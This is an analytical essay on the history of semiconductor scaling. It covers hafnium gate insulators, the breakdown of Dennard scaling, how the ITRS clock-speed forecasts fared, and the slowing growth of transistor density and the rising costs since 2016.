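Intel and other large chipmakers began looking for a new insulator in the mid-1990s. In 1998 Thompson and colleagues listed four leading candidates but had doubts about all of them: silicon nitride, tantalum oxide, titanium oxide and a compound of barium, strontium and titanium. Silicon nitride over a film of silicon dioxide would reduce the effective thickness by only 0.3 nanometres before it leaked too much. The others needed a metal gate. A metal such as tungsten would make short channels harder to control, because its electrical properties fall midway between those required for the two types of transistor on a chip. Hafnium was not on the list, although Mark Bohr, one of Thompson's co-authors, later helped develop Intel's hafnium transistors.

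Tak Ning of IBM was also pessimistic. Design & Reuse's *Solutions to CMOS scaling limits are appearing, conference hears* quotes him as saying "we are asking for a miracle" in expecting another material to match silicon as well as its own oxide does. Silicon dioxide grows directly on the wafer and forms an unusually clean boundary with it. A replacement had to meet many requirements, of which a high *k* was probably the easiest.

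Intel's engineers tested oxides of aluminium, titanium, tantalum, hafnium, zirconium and lanthanum, and compounds of hafnium and zirconium with silicon. They built simple capacitors with these materials and charged and discharged them repeatedly. For two years every material performed badly. Charge got stuck in the insulator, so the capacitors behaved differently after each cycle. This was a problem because a transistor has to switch at the same voltage every time.

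The fault lay in their two methods of making the layers, both of which left surfaces with tiny gaps that trapped charge. They switched to atomic layer deposition, in which a gas reacts with the surface until a single layer of atoms covers it. The reaction then stops because the gas has nothing left to react with. A second gas adds the next layer. Hafnium and zirconium insulators made this way were much more stable.

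The first transistors with these insulators took too much voltage to turn on, and charge moved through the channel too slowly. Other companies had the same problems. Simulations and experiments showed that both problems came from combining the new insulator with a polysilicon gate. A high-*k* material contains many small pairs of positive and negative charge, which is why it responds strongly to a field. These pairs also vibrate, and the vibrations scatter electrons in the channel. A metal gate has hundreds of times more mobile electrons than a polysilicon one, enough to screen the channel from the vibrations. Metal also bonds better with the insulator, which solved the voltage problem.

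Intel avoided the difficulty with tungsten by choosing two metals, one for each type of transistor. No metal had exactly the right properties by itself, so the engineers had to learn to adjust those properties. By mid-2003 they had working transistors of both types, built with older 130-nanometre technology. That November, Intel announced that it had identified the materials it needed.

Chipmakers also had to decide when to add the metal. They normally built the gate before heating the wafer to repair damage to the surrounding silicon, but few suitable metals could survive the heat. Intel decided to add the metal afterwards, which many competitors considered too difficult. Another approach turned the polysilicon gate into a compound of silicon and nickel after the heating. It looked simpler, but nearly everyone had abandoned it by late 2006 because nobody could get its electrical properties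 close enough to the required values.

In late 2004, Intel committed to using the new transistor in its next generation of processors. In January 2006 it had a working memory chip with over a billion transistors, and some of its engineers were surprised by how well it worked. A year later Intel had working processors. Urgent Communications' *Intel, IBM announce chip breakthroughs* reports that IBM announced a hafnium-based gate at the same time as Intel. Production of Intel's first hafnium processors, the Penryn family, began in the second half of 2007. The 2001 roadmap had estimated that a high-*k* insulator might be necessary by about 2005, probably first for low-power chips such as those in portable devices. The insulator arrived two years later than that, in a family of processors for computers ranging from laptops to servers.

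The industry had therefore known about the problem for decades, and for several years had a good estimate of when it would arrive, but the solution stayed uncertain almost until it went on sale. In April 2007, months before Penryn, Semiconductor Digest reported "little consensus" on the options. People agreed that the insulator would contain hafnium, but not on which hafnium compound to use or which metal to put on top. A forecaster in 1999 could have been right about the physics and still had no good way to tell whether the search would succeed. Several large companies were looking, which improved the odds, but many of them were stuck on the same problems.

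Hafnium ended the reliance on silicon dioxide, which was one of the conditions Hoeneisen and Mead had attached to their limits. Flat transistors lasted a few years longer. Taur (2002) had judged that a channel length of 25 nanometres was probably close to the limit for conventional designs, because of tunnelling and because voltages could not keep falling. Intel's last flat transistors for its leading processors had gates about 30 nanometres long. In 2012 the company began selling processors in which the channel is a thin fin standing up from the wafer, with the gate wrapped around three sides. The gate controls the channel more firmly from three sides than from above, without needing a thinner insulator.

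## The end of Dennard scaling in the mid-2000s

Hafnium insulators and fin-shaped channels let transistors keep shrinking, but they couldn't restore the steady drop in voltage that had ended by then. From the mid-1990s, chipmakers lowered the voltage of each new generation of chips along with the size of the transistors, which let them fit in more transistors and run them faster without an equal rise in heat. By about 2005 the voltage had almost stopped falling, and clock speeds stalled. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, had pointed out the cause in 1974. Engineers did not overcome this limit, although they got past the supposed limits on line width and insulator thickness.

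### Dennard's rules

Dennard and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink every part of a MOS transistor in proportion. The transistor has "a set of very convenient scaling properties", according to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012), and the most convenient one concerns heat.

Suppose the length and width of the channel and the thickness of the gate insulator all fall by a factor *k* (here just a scale factor, not the dielectric constant). The voltages fall by *k* too, and the concentration of dopants rises by *k*, which keeps the depletion regions in proportion. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same. The rest follows:

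- Capacitance is proportional to area divided by thickness. Area falls by *k*² and thickness by *k*, so capacitance falls by *k*.
- Current depends on how densely charge fills the channel, how fast the charge moves and how wide the channel is. With a constant field only the width changes, so current falls by *k*.
- Delay, the time one transistor takes to switch the next, is capacitance × voltage / current. It falls by *k* × *k* / *k*, or *k*.
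- Power is voltage × current, so it falls by *k*².

Since *k*² times as many transistors fit into the same area, power per unit area doesn't change. In a typical step between process nodes, *k* is 1.4, so a chip of the same size has twice as many transistors, each about 40 percent faster and using half the power, and it gets no hotter.

To see what happens when the voltage stays fixed, it helps to write power in another way. Lecture slides in University of Notre Dame's *CMOS VLSI Design* show that charging and discharging a capacitance *C* uses an energy of *CV*² per clock cycle, so at a clock speed *f*

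power per transistor = C × V² × f

The table gives each quantity after one generation with *k* = 1.4, as a multiple of its old value.

| Quantity | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed, clock 1.4 times faster | Voltage and clock both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Capacitance | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 |
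| Power per unit area | 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

If voltage stayed fixed while clocks sped up with each generation, the heat from each square millimetre would increase 29-fold over five generations. Even at a constant clock speed, it would rise by 40 percent per generation. To prevent that rise, designers would have to slow the clock by 29 percent each generation or leave more of the transistors idle.

### How closely chipmakers followed the rules

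Chipmakers ignored the rule about voltage at first. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the supply stayed at 5 volts for four generations, as features shrank from 2 micrometres in the early 1980s to 0.5 micrometres in the mid-1990s. According to the middle column of the table, this would have multiplied power per unit area by about 15. Chipmakers could do this because they were also switching to CMOS circuits, which pair the two kinds of MOS transistor so that current flows almost only while the circuit changes state. A CMOS processor used about a tenth as much power as a similar processor of the older type.

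That saving came only once. From 0.5 micrometres onwards, chipmakers set the supply voltage at roughly 10 volts per micrometre of feature size, so it fell from 5 volts at 0.5 micrometres to 1.3 volts at 0.13. This was close to Dennard's rule, but power per unit area still rose 30-fold over the period that Horowitz and colleagues examined, mainly because clock speeds doubled with each generation while transistors got only about 1.4 times faster.

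The rest of the increase in clock speed came from pipelining. A processor splits the work on each instruction into stages and completes one stage per clock tick, so shorter stages allow faster ticks. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) measures the length of a stage in delays of an inverter, the simplest logic circuit. A stage took 32 delays at the 180-nanometre node and 24 to 26 at 130 nanometres. The report assumes that stages would get no shorter than 12 delays, because a usable clock pulse needs at least 6 to 8 and storing the stage's result takes another 2 or 3. Clock speeds would therefore have grown more slowly even if the voltage had kept falling. Doubling with every two-year generation requires growth of 41 percent a year, but transistor speed was improving by only about 17 percent a year.

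### Why the voltage stopped falling

The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on. If the supply voltage falls and the threshold doesn't, less voltage is left to drive current through the channel. Suppose the current is proportional to the difference between the two, the threshold stays at 0.3 volts, and the supply starts at 1.2 volts and falls by a factor of 1.4 per generation. If everything else follows Dennard's rules, the transistors get 21 percent faster in the first generation and 10 percent faster in the second, but 14 percent slower in the third.

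The threshold therefore has to fall too, but a transistor below its threshold is never completely off. The electrons in the source have a range of thermal energies, and the gate only puts up a barrier that most of them can't cross. The share that gets over the barrier falls exponentially with its height:

leakage = I₀ × 10^(−threshold / S)

Here *I*₀ is the current at the threshold, and *S* is the change in gate voltage that changes the current tenfold. In an ordinary transistor, *S* can't be lower than the thermal voltage (about 26 millivolts at room temperature) times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 60 millivolts. This limit depends on temperature and not on the size of the transistor, so shrinking the transistor doesn't lower it.

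Real chips run hot and their gates don't control the channel perfectly, both of which raise *S*. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that cutting leakage 100-fold takes about 160 millivolts of added threshold voltage, which makes *S* about 80. At that value, lowering a threshold from 0.4 volts to 0.29 multiplies the leakage by 27. Lowering it again, to 0.20 volts, brings the total increase to about 280-fold.

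This leakage is separate from the current that tunnels through a thin gate insulator, and a better insulator doesn't remove it. Dennard's original paper warned that engineers "must accept the fact that the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired", and that this would matter most for small dynamic memories, although Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* says the paper ignored leakage. In 1995 Dennard and two colleagues, Davari and Shahidi, published guidelines for scaling up to 2004. They explained why the threshold voltage could not keep falling and judged that the problem would stay manageable until then, which was about right.

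The industry's planners also understood the physics. In the 2001 roadmap tables that Kahng presented, the threshold voltage for leading processors falls from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.003 volts in 2016, while leakage rises a thousandfold, to 10 microamperes per micrometre of transistor width. The threshold therefore falls 62 millivolts for each tenfold rise in leakage, almost exactly the theoretical minimum. But these transistors would have been hard to use, because a billion of them, each a tenth of a micrometre wide, would leak 1,000 amperes when switched off, wasting 400 watts at the planned supply of 0.4 volts. Kahng's slides suggest using the fastest transistors only where a chip needs them.

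Designers stopped lowering the threshold voltage long before that point. A lower threshold lets a chip run at the same speed from a lower supply voltage, which saves switching power, but it also increases leakage. Horowitz and colleagues put the best compromise at the point where leakage uses about 30 percent as much power as switching. For an inverter at the 90-nanometre node, the best threshold was between 0.18 and 0.19 volts for supplies of 0.7, 0.85 and 1 volt. The 2001 roadmap had planned for 0.09 volts by 2005.

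The supply voltage stalled as a result, and planners kept postponing the date when high-performance processors would run on 0.5 volts. The 2001 edition gave 2013, the 2005 edition after 2018, and the 2007 edition after 2022. According to Cross's report in *The Economist*, *Double, double, toil and trouble*, transistors in use in 2016 still needed about 0.7 volts.

### The clock-speed forecasts

Forecasts of clock speed had recently been accurate. The 1999 roadmap predicted 2.1 GHz (billion ticks per second) for 2001, and Design & Reuse reported that year that processors were reaching it. *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young 2005), a lecture by an Intel engineer, lists clock speeds of 0.1 GHz for 1991, 2.0 GHz for 2001 and 3.8 GHz for 2005. These figures imply growth of 35 percent a year from 1991 to 2001 and 17 percent a year from 2001 to 2005.

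There were signs of trouble by the 90-nanometre node. TU Wien's *CPU clock speed* notes that companies kept releasing faster 130-nanometre processors long after 90-nanometre ones had gone on sale, apparently because the newer process was slow to deliver higher speeds. In April 2005 Intel and AMD announced the first dual-core versions of their top PC processors, which put two processors on one chip. *Live Law, Dying Corollaries* (2005), a blog post from that week, explains that both companies had concluded raising clock speed was no longer enough.

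Three months later, Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, a member of the roadmap committee, called the proposals for the 2005 edition "significantly more aggressive" than earlier ones on several measures, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005). The 2005 edition's clock speed for 2007 was 38 percent higher than the 2001 edition's. The table compares the 2001 figures, from Kahng's slides, with those in ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) and *Executive Summary* (2007).

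| Year | 2001 edition (GHz) | 2005 edition (GHz) | 2007 edition (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 23.0 | 7.3 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | – | 73.1 | 12.4 |

The 2007 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors halved the starting point of its clock-speed forecast and cut the growth rate from about 17 percent a year to 8. Together, these changes lowered the forecast for 2020 by a factor of six. A footnote explains that clock speeds had recently slowed and that designers would have to sacrifice speed to keep each chip below 200 watts.

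Under the 2005 figures, the clock was to speed up 7.9-fold between 2007 and 2020 while features shrank from 65 to 14 nanometres, which would raise capacitance per unit area 4.6-fold. If the supply voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.5 volts, dividing *V*² by 4.8, power per unit area would rise roughly 7.5-fold, and a 189-watt processor would then use about 1,400 watts. The same calculation for the 2007 edition, which forecast 0.65 volts for 2020, still gives a fourfold increase. Even the reduced forecast therefore relied on designers finding ways to switch far fewer transistors in each clock cycle.

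The 2007 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors forecast a clock speed of 14.3 GHz for 2022, which turned out to be much too high. The 2011 edition seems to have lowered the forecast growth rate again, to about 4 percent a year, although it also changed how clock speed was measured. In 2024 Intel released a desktop processor, the Core i9-14900KS, that reaches 6.2 GHz in short bursts. That is growth of 2.6 percent a year from 3.8 GHz in 2005.

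### Predictions or targets

Whether the planners made a forecasting error depends on whether their numbers were predictions or targets. In 2002, Kahng, who chaired the group responsible for chip design, listed "Requirement" versus "Prediction" among the roadmap's tensions. The introduction to the 2007 edition describes the roadmap as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus, and cautions readers not to assume that the industry will achieve every number in it. On this reading, 73 GHz was a challenge that engineers failed to meet.

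But according to the same introduction, when a solution is known, readers may use the targets as a guide to forecasting, and the foreword to the 2001 edition describes the document as predicting the main trends of the next 15 years. The 2005 edition also gave a clock speed for 2005 itself, which can hardly have been a target. That figure was 5.2 GHz, while Intel's fastest processor ran at 3.8 GHz, though the two aren't fully comparable because the roadmap's figure is for the "local" clock, which can be faster than a signal that has to cross the whole chip.

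The planners' revisions also suggest that they treated the clock speeds as a forecast. Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* identifies a 17 percent annual increase in transistor speed as the roadmap's key target, and the 2007 edition kept it. The planners lowered only the clock speeds, partly because actual clock speeds had slowed. Other specialists had similar expectations. *Clocking multi-GHz systems*, a book chapter written when the fastest processors ran slightly above 3 GHz, predicted 10 GHz within five years.

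Sebastian Nickel, who investigated the episode, was puzzled that the planners did not list the limit on a chip's total power as a reason for slower clocks until 2007. Their 2005 list mentioned heat, but only as an argument against ever shorter pipeline stages, and they still let clock speed rise as fast as transistor speed. Nickel wrote to people in the industry to ask whether the earlier editions had failed to predict the problem or had just set ambitious targets. Only Dennard addressed that question, saying that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game" but declining to comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts".

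As Nickel observed, a sensible bet depends on the payoffs as well as the odds. If being unprepared for a 10 GHz processor would cost a company ten times as much as preparing for one, preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 10 percent. Dennard's reply explains why companies might plan for fast clocks without expecting them. It doesn't make the tables a good guide to future computer speeds, and readers couldn't tell which numbers the planners believed.

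### More transistors without faster clocks

Transistor counts kept rising after Dennard's rules failed. The largest chip in Young's 2005 lecture had 1.7 billion transistors, and Nvidia's Rubin has nearly 200 times as many. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026), a blog post, argues that without the rules, adding transistors would eventually have melted the chip. That would be true if every transistor kept switching ever faster.

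A trend can therefore continue after the benefit people inferred from it stops. For decades, new generations of chips had made existing programs faster without extra work from programmers, and many people came to think of this as part of Moore's law. The glossary of the 2007 roadmap even attributes to Moore the observation that processor performance doubles every 1.5 to 2 years, although the same edition halved the projected growth of clock speeds.

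Designers could still use extra transistors to make a single processor do more per clock cycle, but performance grew much more slowly than the number of transistors. Kahng cites "Pollack's rule", which says that a new processor design takes up two to three times the area of the old one and performs only about 50 percent better. If 2.5 times the transistors give 1.5 times the performance, doubling the transistors gives about 1.36 times the performance. With one doubling every two years and a constant clock speed, a single processor would improve by 17 percent a year, compared with the 50 percent a year that Moore reported for 1971 to 2003.

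Putting several processors, or cores, on a chip makes better use of transistors and power. Two cores at half speed can do as much work as one at full speed, and the slower clock lets them run at a lower voltage. If that voltage is 20 percent lower, the pair uses 64 percent as much power as the single core (2 × 0.8² × 0.5). Kahng recommended this approach in his 2002 slides, and the 2005 roadmap projected that the number of cores would double with each generation. Doubling every three years from two cores in 2005 would have given desktop chips about 25 by 2016, but Cross reports that most had four, eight or 16.

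Software was one obstacle, because programmers have to divide a task into parts that can run at the same time. Cross quotes Doug Burger of Microsoft, who says this is "really hard", and notes that for some mathematical tasks it is impossible. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel, *n* cores speed up the whole task by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

By Amdahl's law, if 90 percent of a program's work can be split among cores, the program runs 6.4 times faster on 16 cores than on one, and 9.9 times faster on 1,000. No number of cores can make it more than ten times faster, because the remaining tenth of the work still runs on one core.

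Specialised chips avoid some of the waste in a general-purpose processor. Bob Colwell, who helped design Intel's Pentium chips, told Cross that tailoring hardware to a particular mathematical task can improve performance 100- to 1,000-fold. The Myriad 2, a specialised chip for computer vision, uses less than a watt, about 1 percent as much as a desktop processor. Such designs were less attractive when general-purpose processors doubled in speed every couple of years, because customers could soon get much of the same improvement without paying for a new design.

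## The forecast that shrinking would stop in 2021, and chip density since

In 2016, the last edition of the international semiconductor roadmap forecast that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because smaller ones would no longer be economical. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres, or about 190 per square millimetre. Nvidia's Rubin, from 2026, has about 210 million per square millimetre.

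The forecast date of 2021 was wrong. Density has kept rising since then, but more slowly than before, and shorter gates have contributed little to the rise. The planners were more accurate about what would replace shrinking, although much of what they predicted is also late.

### What the last roadmap forecast

The forecast concerned the gate length, the distance the gate covers between a transistor's source and drain. *More Moore* (2015), the chapter on logic and memory chips in the last edition of the ITRS, predicted that existing designs such as the fin would last two or three more nodes, until the end of 2020. After that there would be no room to shorten the gate, because the fins and the metal contacts beside the gate could not get much narrower. Digital News Asia's *Doomsday prediction for transistors* says the previous edition forecast that gates would keep shrinking until at least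 2028, and attributes the change purely to cost.

The planners expected new structures to take over. Gates would surround the channel completely, some channels would later stand upright, and chipmakers would stack layers of transistors. They expected shrinking this type of transistor to become ineffective or very costly only after 2030. The chapter also lists gates shorter than 10 nanometres among the challenges for 2023 to 2030, which seems to conflict with a halt in 2021. That passage may be left over from an older edition.

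Journalists drew different conclusions from the roadmap. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) described Moore's law as "grinding to a halt". Engadget's *Roadmap says transistors will stop shrinking in 5 years* (2016) more cautiously put the law "on notice", while Vice's *Moore's Law Is About To Be Reborn* emphasized the move to vertical structures. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) was closest to the roadmap, reporting that layering would probably keep density rising.

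The gloomier verdicts were understandable. Intel's first 14-nanometre chips had been nearly a year late, and its 10-nanometre ones had already been delayed from 2016 to 2017 (they reached volume production in 2019). Cross cites the supercomputing expert Marc Snir, who pointed out that the roadmap had been too optimistic for a decade. Its forecast that shrinking would stop must therefore have made the end seem close.

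The planners blamed the press. In a passage of the executive summary quoted by HPCwire, they complained that casual observers mistake the end of one scaling method for the end of Moore's law, when in fact "where one method ended the next took over". That is a fair description of how lithography has switched mechanisms. But they also wrote that the trend had continued "unabated" for 50 years, which ignores the slowdown Moore forecast in 1975.

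Forecasts soon put the end of shrinking later than 2021. An early white paper from the successor roadmap, the IRDS, put it at about 2024, according to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) projects that shrinking will level off around 2028, with no room for more after 2031. The Belgian research centre imec now expects the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, to stop shrinking around 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

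The expected minimum gate pitch did not fall as the predicted end of shrinking moved later. In the 2020 roadmap, the gate pitch stops shrinking at 38 nanometres, while imec expects it to stay at 42 nanometres until the mid-2030s. So the later date mostly reflects how slowly chipmakers are approaching the limit, and is little evidence of any new way around it.

### From fins to stacked transistors

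In a flat transistor, the gate lies on the surface and has poor control over current that leaks deeper down. This limits the shortest practical gate to about 25 nanometres, according to SemiWiki's summary of a presentation by TSMC's Jin Cai. In a fin transistor, the gate covers three sides of the fin and can be as short as about 2.5 times the fin's thickness. Intel's 2012 fin transistors also switched 37 percent faster than flat transistors of the same size.

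Thinner fins would allow still shorter gates, but manufacturers can't make them thin and uniform enough. Victor Moroz of the design-software company Synopsys, quoted by Lammers in a trade magazine, says that printing and etching make fin thickness vary with a standard deviation of about 0.6 nanometres. Fins thinner than about 3.5 nanometres may collapse, so a target of 5.5 nanometres leaves a margin of a little over three standard deviations. A gate 2.5 times as long as that thickness is about 14 nanometres long.

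The next design, gate-all-around, replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets and surrounds each sheet with the gate. Manufacturers grow the sheets as layers of crystal, which controls their thickness to within 0.2 nanometres (again one standard deviation), so the sheets can be thinner than a fin. Samsung introduced these transistors in 2022. By the end of 2025, Samsung, Intel and TSMC were all producing chips with them, in the generation the industry calls 2 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. Intel (2024) has made transistors of this kind in the laboratory with gates 6 nanometres long.

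A shorter gate doesn't bring transistors much closer together, because the gate pitch also has to fit a metal contact and two insulating spacers. In the 2020 roadmap's final dimensions, the gate takes up 12 nanometres of the 38-nanometre pitch and the contact about 14, which leaves 6 for each spacer. A narrower contact would have too much resistance.

Chipmakers have therefore turned to the other dimension, height. Designers build logic from ready-made blocks called standard cells, which sit in rows and all have the same height. Engineers measure this height in tracks, the parallel lanes available for wires. Cells get shorter when the wires are finer, when there are fewer tracks, or when each transistor uses fewer fins side by side. Manufacturers make the remaining fins taller so that they still carry enough current.

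Wires that supply power take up some of this space, leaving less for signal wires. Intel's newest process, 18A, moves the power wires to the back of the wafer, which frees room on the front and delivers power with less loss. But TSMC's competing process, N2, is still denser, even though it keeps its power wires on the front.

Stacking transistors would save more space. The two types in a CMOS circuit now sit side by side, and chipmakers plan to put one on top of the other. Semiconductor Digest reports that TSMC has built a working inverter this way, with a gate pitch of 48 nanometres, but an inverter needs only one stacked pair, whereas a processor needs billions. The 2020 roadmap forecast this step for 2028, while imec expects it around 2033. In flash memory, which is used for storage, manufacturers began selling chips with stacked cells in 2013 and had reached 96 layers in volume production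 by 2020.

Paolo Gargini of the ITRS sees these layouts as a return to Moore's 1975 analysis. He told Communications of the ACM that gains over the next decade would come from what Moore had called cleverness, though Moore thought in 1975 that it was nearly used up.

### How fast density has grown

The whole-chip record suggests a moderate slowdown. Intel's Ivy Bridge processor of 2012, its first with fins, had 1.4 billion transistors on 160 square millimetres, or 8.8 million per square millimetre. From the 4004 to Ivy Bridge, density doubled every 2.6 years. From Ivy Bridge to Rubin it doubled every 3.1 years. (Measured from Moore's 1965 article, density took longer to double, because Moore's figure was for components at the closest possible spacing. The 4004 had only half that density six years later.)

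Comparing whole chips is awkward because Ivy Bridge is a general-purpose processor and Rubin is not. Specialists more often compare manufacturing processes by logic density, the number of transistors per square millimetre of standard cells. They estimate it from the gate pitch and cell height. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* recommends these dimensions over node names.

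Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* works through the usual formula, which averages two common cells. One has 4 transistors and is 3 gate pitches wide. The other has 32 transistors and is 19 gate pitches wide. With weights of 60 and 40 percent,

logic density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) / (gate pitch × cell height) = 1.47 / (gate pitch × cell height)

Older processes such as TSMC's N7 need an extra gate pitch in every cell to separate it from its neighbour, which lowers the formula's constant from 1.47 to 1.24. For Intel's 10-nanometre process, the formula gives 100.3 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the 100.8 million that Intel published. The table shows the formula's results for recent processes.

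| Process | Volume production | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Logic density (millions per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 2018 | 57 | 240 | 91 |
| Intel 10 nm | 2019 | 54 | 272 | 100 |
| TSMC N3E | 2024 | 48 | 143 | 215 |
| Intel 18A | Late 2025 | 50 | 160 | 184 |
| TSMC N2 | Late 2025 | 48 | 130 | 236 |

TSMC's logic density rose 2.6-fold in about seven and a half years, a doubling every five and a half years. Intel's doubled about every seven years, and both rates are far slower than the traditional pace.

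The formula also shows where TSMC's gain came from:

2.6 = 1.19 (gate pitch) × 1.85 (cell height) × 1.19 (narrower gaps between cells)

On a logarithmic scale, the shrinking gate pitch accounted for only 18 percent of the increase in density, and the pitch didn't change at all between N3E and N2. The planners of 2016 were therefore right that chipmakers would soon stop increasing density by shortening gates. But chipmakers still found it worthwhile to shrink other features, including the wires that determine the height of a cell.

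Independent estimates of the newest processes disagree. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) gives the same values as the table, 236 million for N2 and 184 million for 18A. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* reports estimates from the analysis firm TechInsights of 313 million for N2, 238 million for 18A and 231 million for Samsung's SF2. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cautions that these figures depend strongly on the assumed mix of cells.

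The formula above can't produce the higher estimate for N2 from dimensions close to the published ones. At a gate pitch of 48 nanometres, that density would require cells 98 nanometres high, which imec doesn't expect until around 2030. TechInsights probably counts differently, so I would not put its figures on the same trend line as the older ones. Even if they are included, TSMC's logic density took more than four years to double. Both sets of estimates make N2 about 30 percent denser than 18A.

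Imec expects the slow pace to continue. The table multiplies its projected gate pitches and cell heights to show how logic density would grow. (The A in the names stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre.)

| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Now | 48 | 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
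| A7 (stacked transistors) | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

On this roadmap's numbers, density would double only every seven or eight years, even if stacked transistors arrive on time. Tom's Hardware nevertheless takes the roadmap as proof that Moore's law "is still here".

### On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking

Processors keep the data they need most often in SRAM, a fast memory on the same silicon as the logic. An SRAM cell stores one bit and normally has six transistors. Intel's 45-nanometre cell took up about 0.35 square micrometres in 2007, and TSMC's N7 cell took up 0.027 in 2018, according to SemiWiki. The area had halved about every three years.

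The encyclopedia article *2 nm process* lists a cell area of 0.0175 square micrometres for TSMC's N2 and 0.021 for Intel's 18A. TSMC's cell area shrank by only a third between 2018 and 2025. At that rate it would take 12 years to halve.

A finished memory block contains circuits for reading and writing as well as memory cells. PhoneArena's *Intel and TSMC's latest advanced nodes compete* reports the same density for Intel and TSMC, 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, although Intel's cell is larger, so Intel's surrounding circuits must take up less space. The density of TSMC's N7 was 25 megabits per square millimetre, so complete blocks have improved about as little as the cells have.

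The 2020 roadmap attributed the slowdown to the spacing of fins and gates. SRAM cells are already laid out very compactly, so designers have few of the layout savings that still help logic. Suppose logic and memory each take up half of an N7 chip. Moving the design to N2 shrinks the logic to 19 percent of the original chip's area and the memory to 32 percent. The whole chip becomes 1.9 times as dense, compared with 2.6 times if memory had shrunk as much as logic, and memory covers more than 60 percent of it.

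### More silicon in one package

Putting several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package raises the total number of transistors without raising the density of any die. It also allows more total silicon than a single die can hold. Each of the two dies in Nvidia's Rubin is close to the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, so Nvidia could hardly have made a single die twice as big.

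Splitting a design can also save money, for the reason Moore gave in 1965. If 70 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies work and flaws fall at random, only 49 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies work (0.7²). A manufacturer that can test the small dies before joining them throws away much less silicon. But joining dies costs money, and signals between dies use more energy than signals within one.

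But the saving happens only once for a given die size. After that, a package with twice as many dies needs twice as much silicon and costs roughly twice as much, so having more transistors per package doesn't make each one cheaper.

Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had 15 billion transistors on a single die of 610 square millimetres, according to *Looking to the Future*, an article on the last ITRS edition. Nvidia's Rubin package has 22 times as many, but they are split between two dies, so each die has only 11 times as many.

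### Factory costs and the price of a transistor

In 1995 Moore told lithographers that money would increasingly limit the pace of progress, because chipmakers would not be able to afford to advance as fast as their engineers could. The 2016 forecast that shrinking would stop in 2021 was based on a version of the same argument.

Rock's law, the doubling of factory costs about every four years, is the usual evidence. Handel Jones of the consultancy International Business Strategies told Cross in 2016 that a leading-edge factory cost about $7 billion, and might cost over $16 billion once the industry reached 5 nanometres in the early 2020s. Rock's law implies about the same rise over five years. Kyu's figure for 2015 was $14 billion, twice Jones's, perhaps because factories differ in size. Digital Trends' *Intel says Moore's Law is alive and well. Nvidia says it's dead* claims that factory costs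 stayed flat from the early 1990s until the pandemic, which neither estimate supports.

An expensive factory can still make cheap chips if it makes enough of them. A $16 billion factory that its owner writes off over five years costs $3.2 billion a year. That is about $5,300 a wafer if the factory makes 600,000 wafers a year, and about $10,700 if it makes 300,000. Rising factory costs therefore drive out companies that don't have enough orders to keep a factory busy. In 2001, 19 companies made logic chips with the most advanced transistors. By 2016 there were four, and GlobalFoundries has since dropped out. Higher costs have probably also slowed the remaining companies, which now introduce a new generation about every three years, although technical difficulty would have slowed them too.

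Customers care about the cost per transistor, which falls only if density rises faster than the cost of each square millimetre of silicon. In the table above, N2 has 10 percent more transistors per unit of area than N3E. If an N2 wafer costs over 10 percent more and the yields are equal, its logic transistors are more expensive. New processes also tend to have lower yields at first. TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* puts yields for Samsung's SF2 at 50 to 60 percent, so each working chip costs nearly twice what it would if every chip worked.

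The roadmaps' targets became much less ambitious. For each new node, the last ITRS edition called for halving the area of a chip while the cost of a wafer rose by less than 25 percent. A 25 percent rise would make the same chip 37.5 percent cheaper (0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625), in line with the stated goal of 35 to 40 percent. Five years later, the IRDS called for cutting the area by 30 percent and the cost of the chip by 15 percent, and allowed wafer costs to rise by up to 30 percent. But if wafer costs did rise by 30 percent, the chip would be only 9 percent cheaper (0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91). To make it 15 percent cheaper, the rise would have to stay below about 21 percent.

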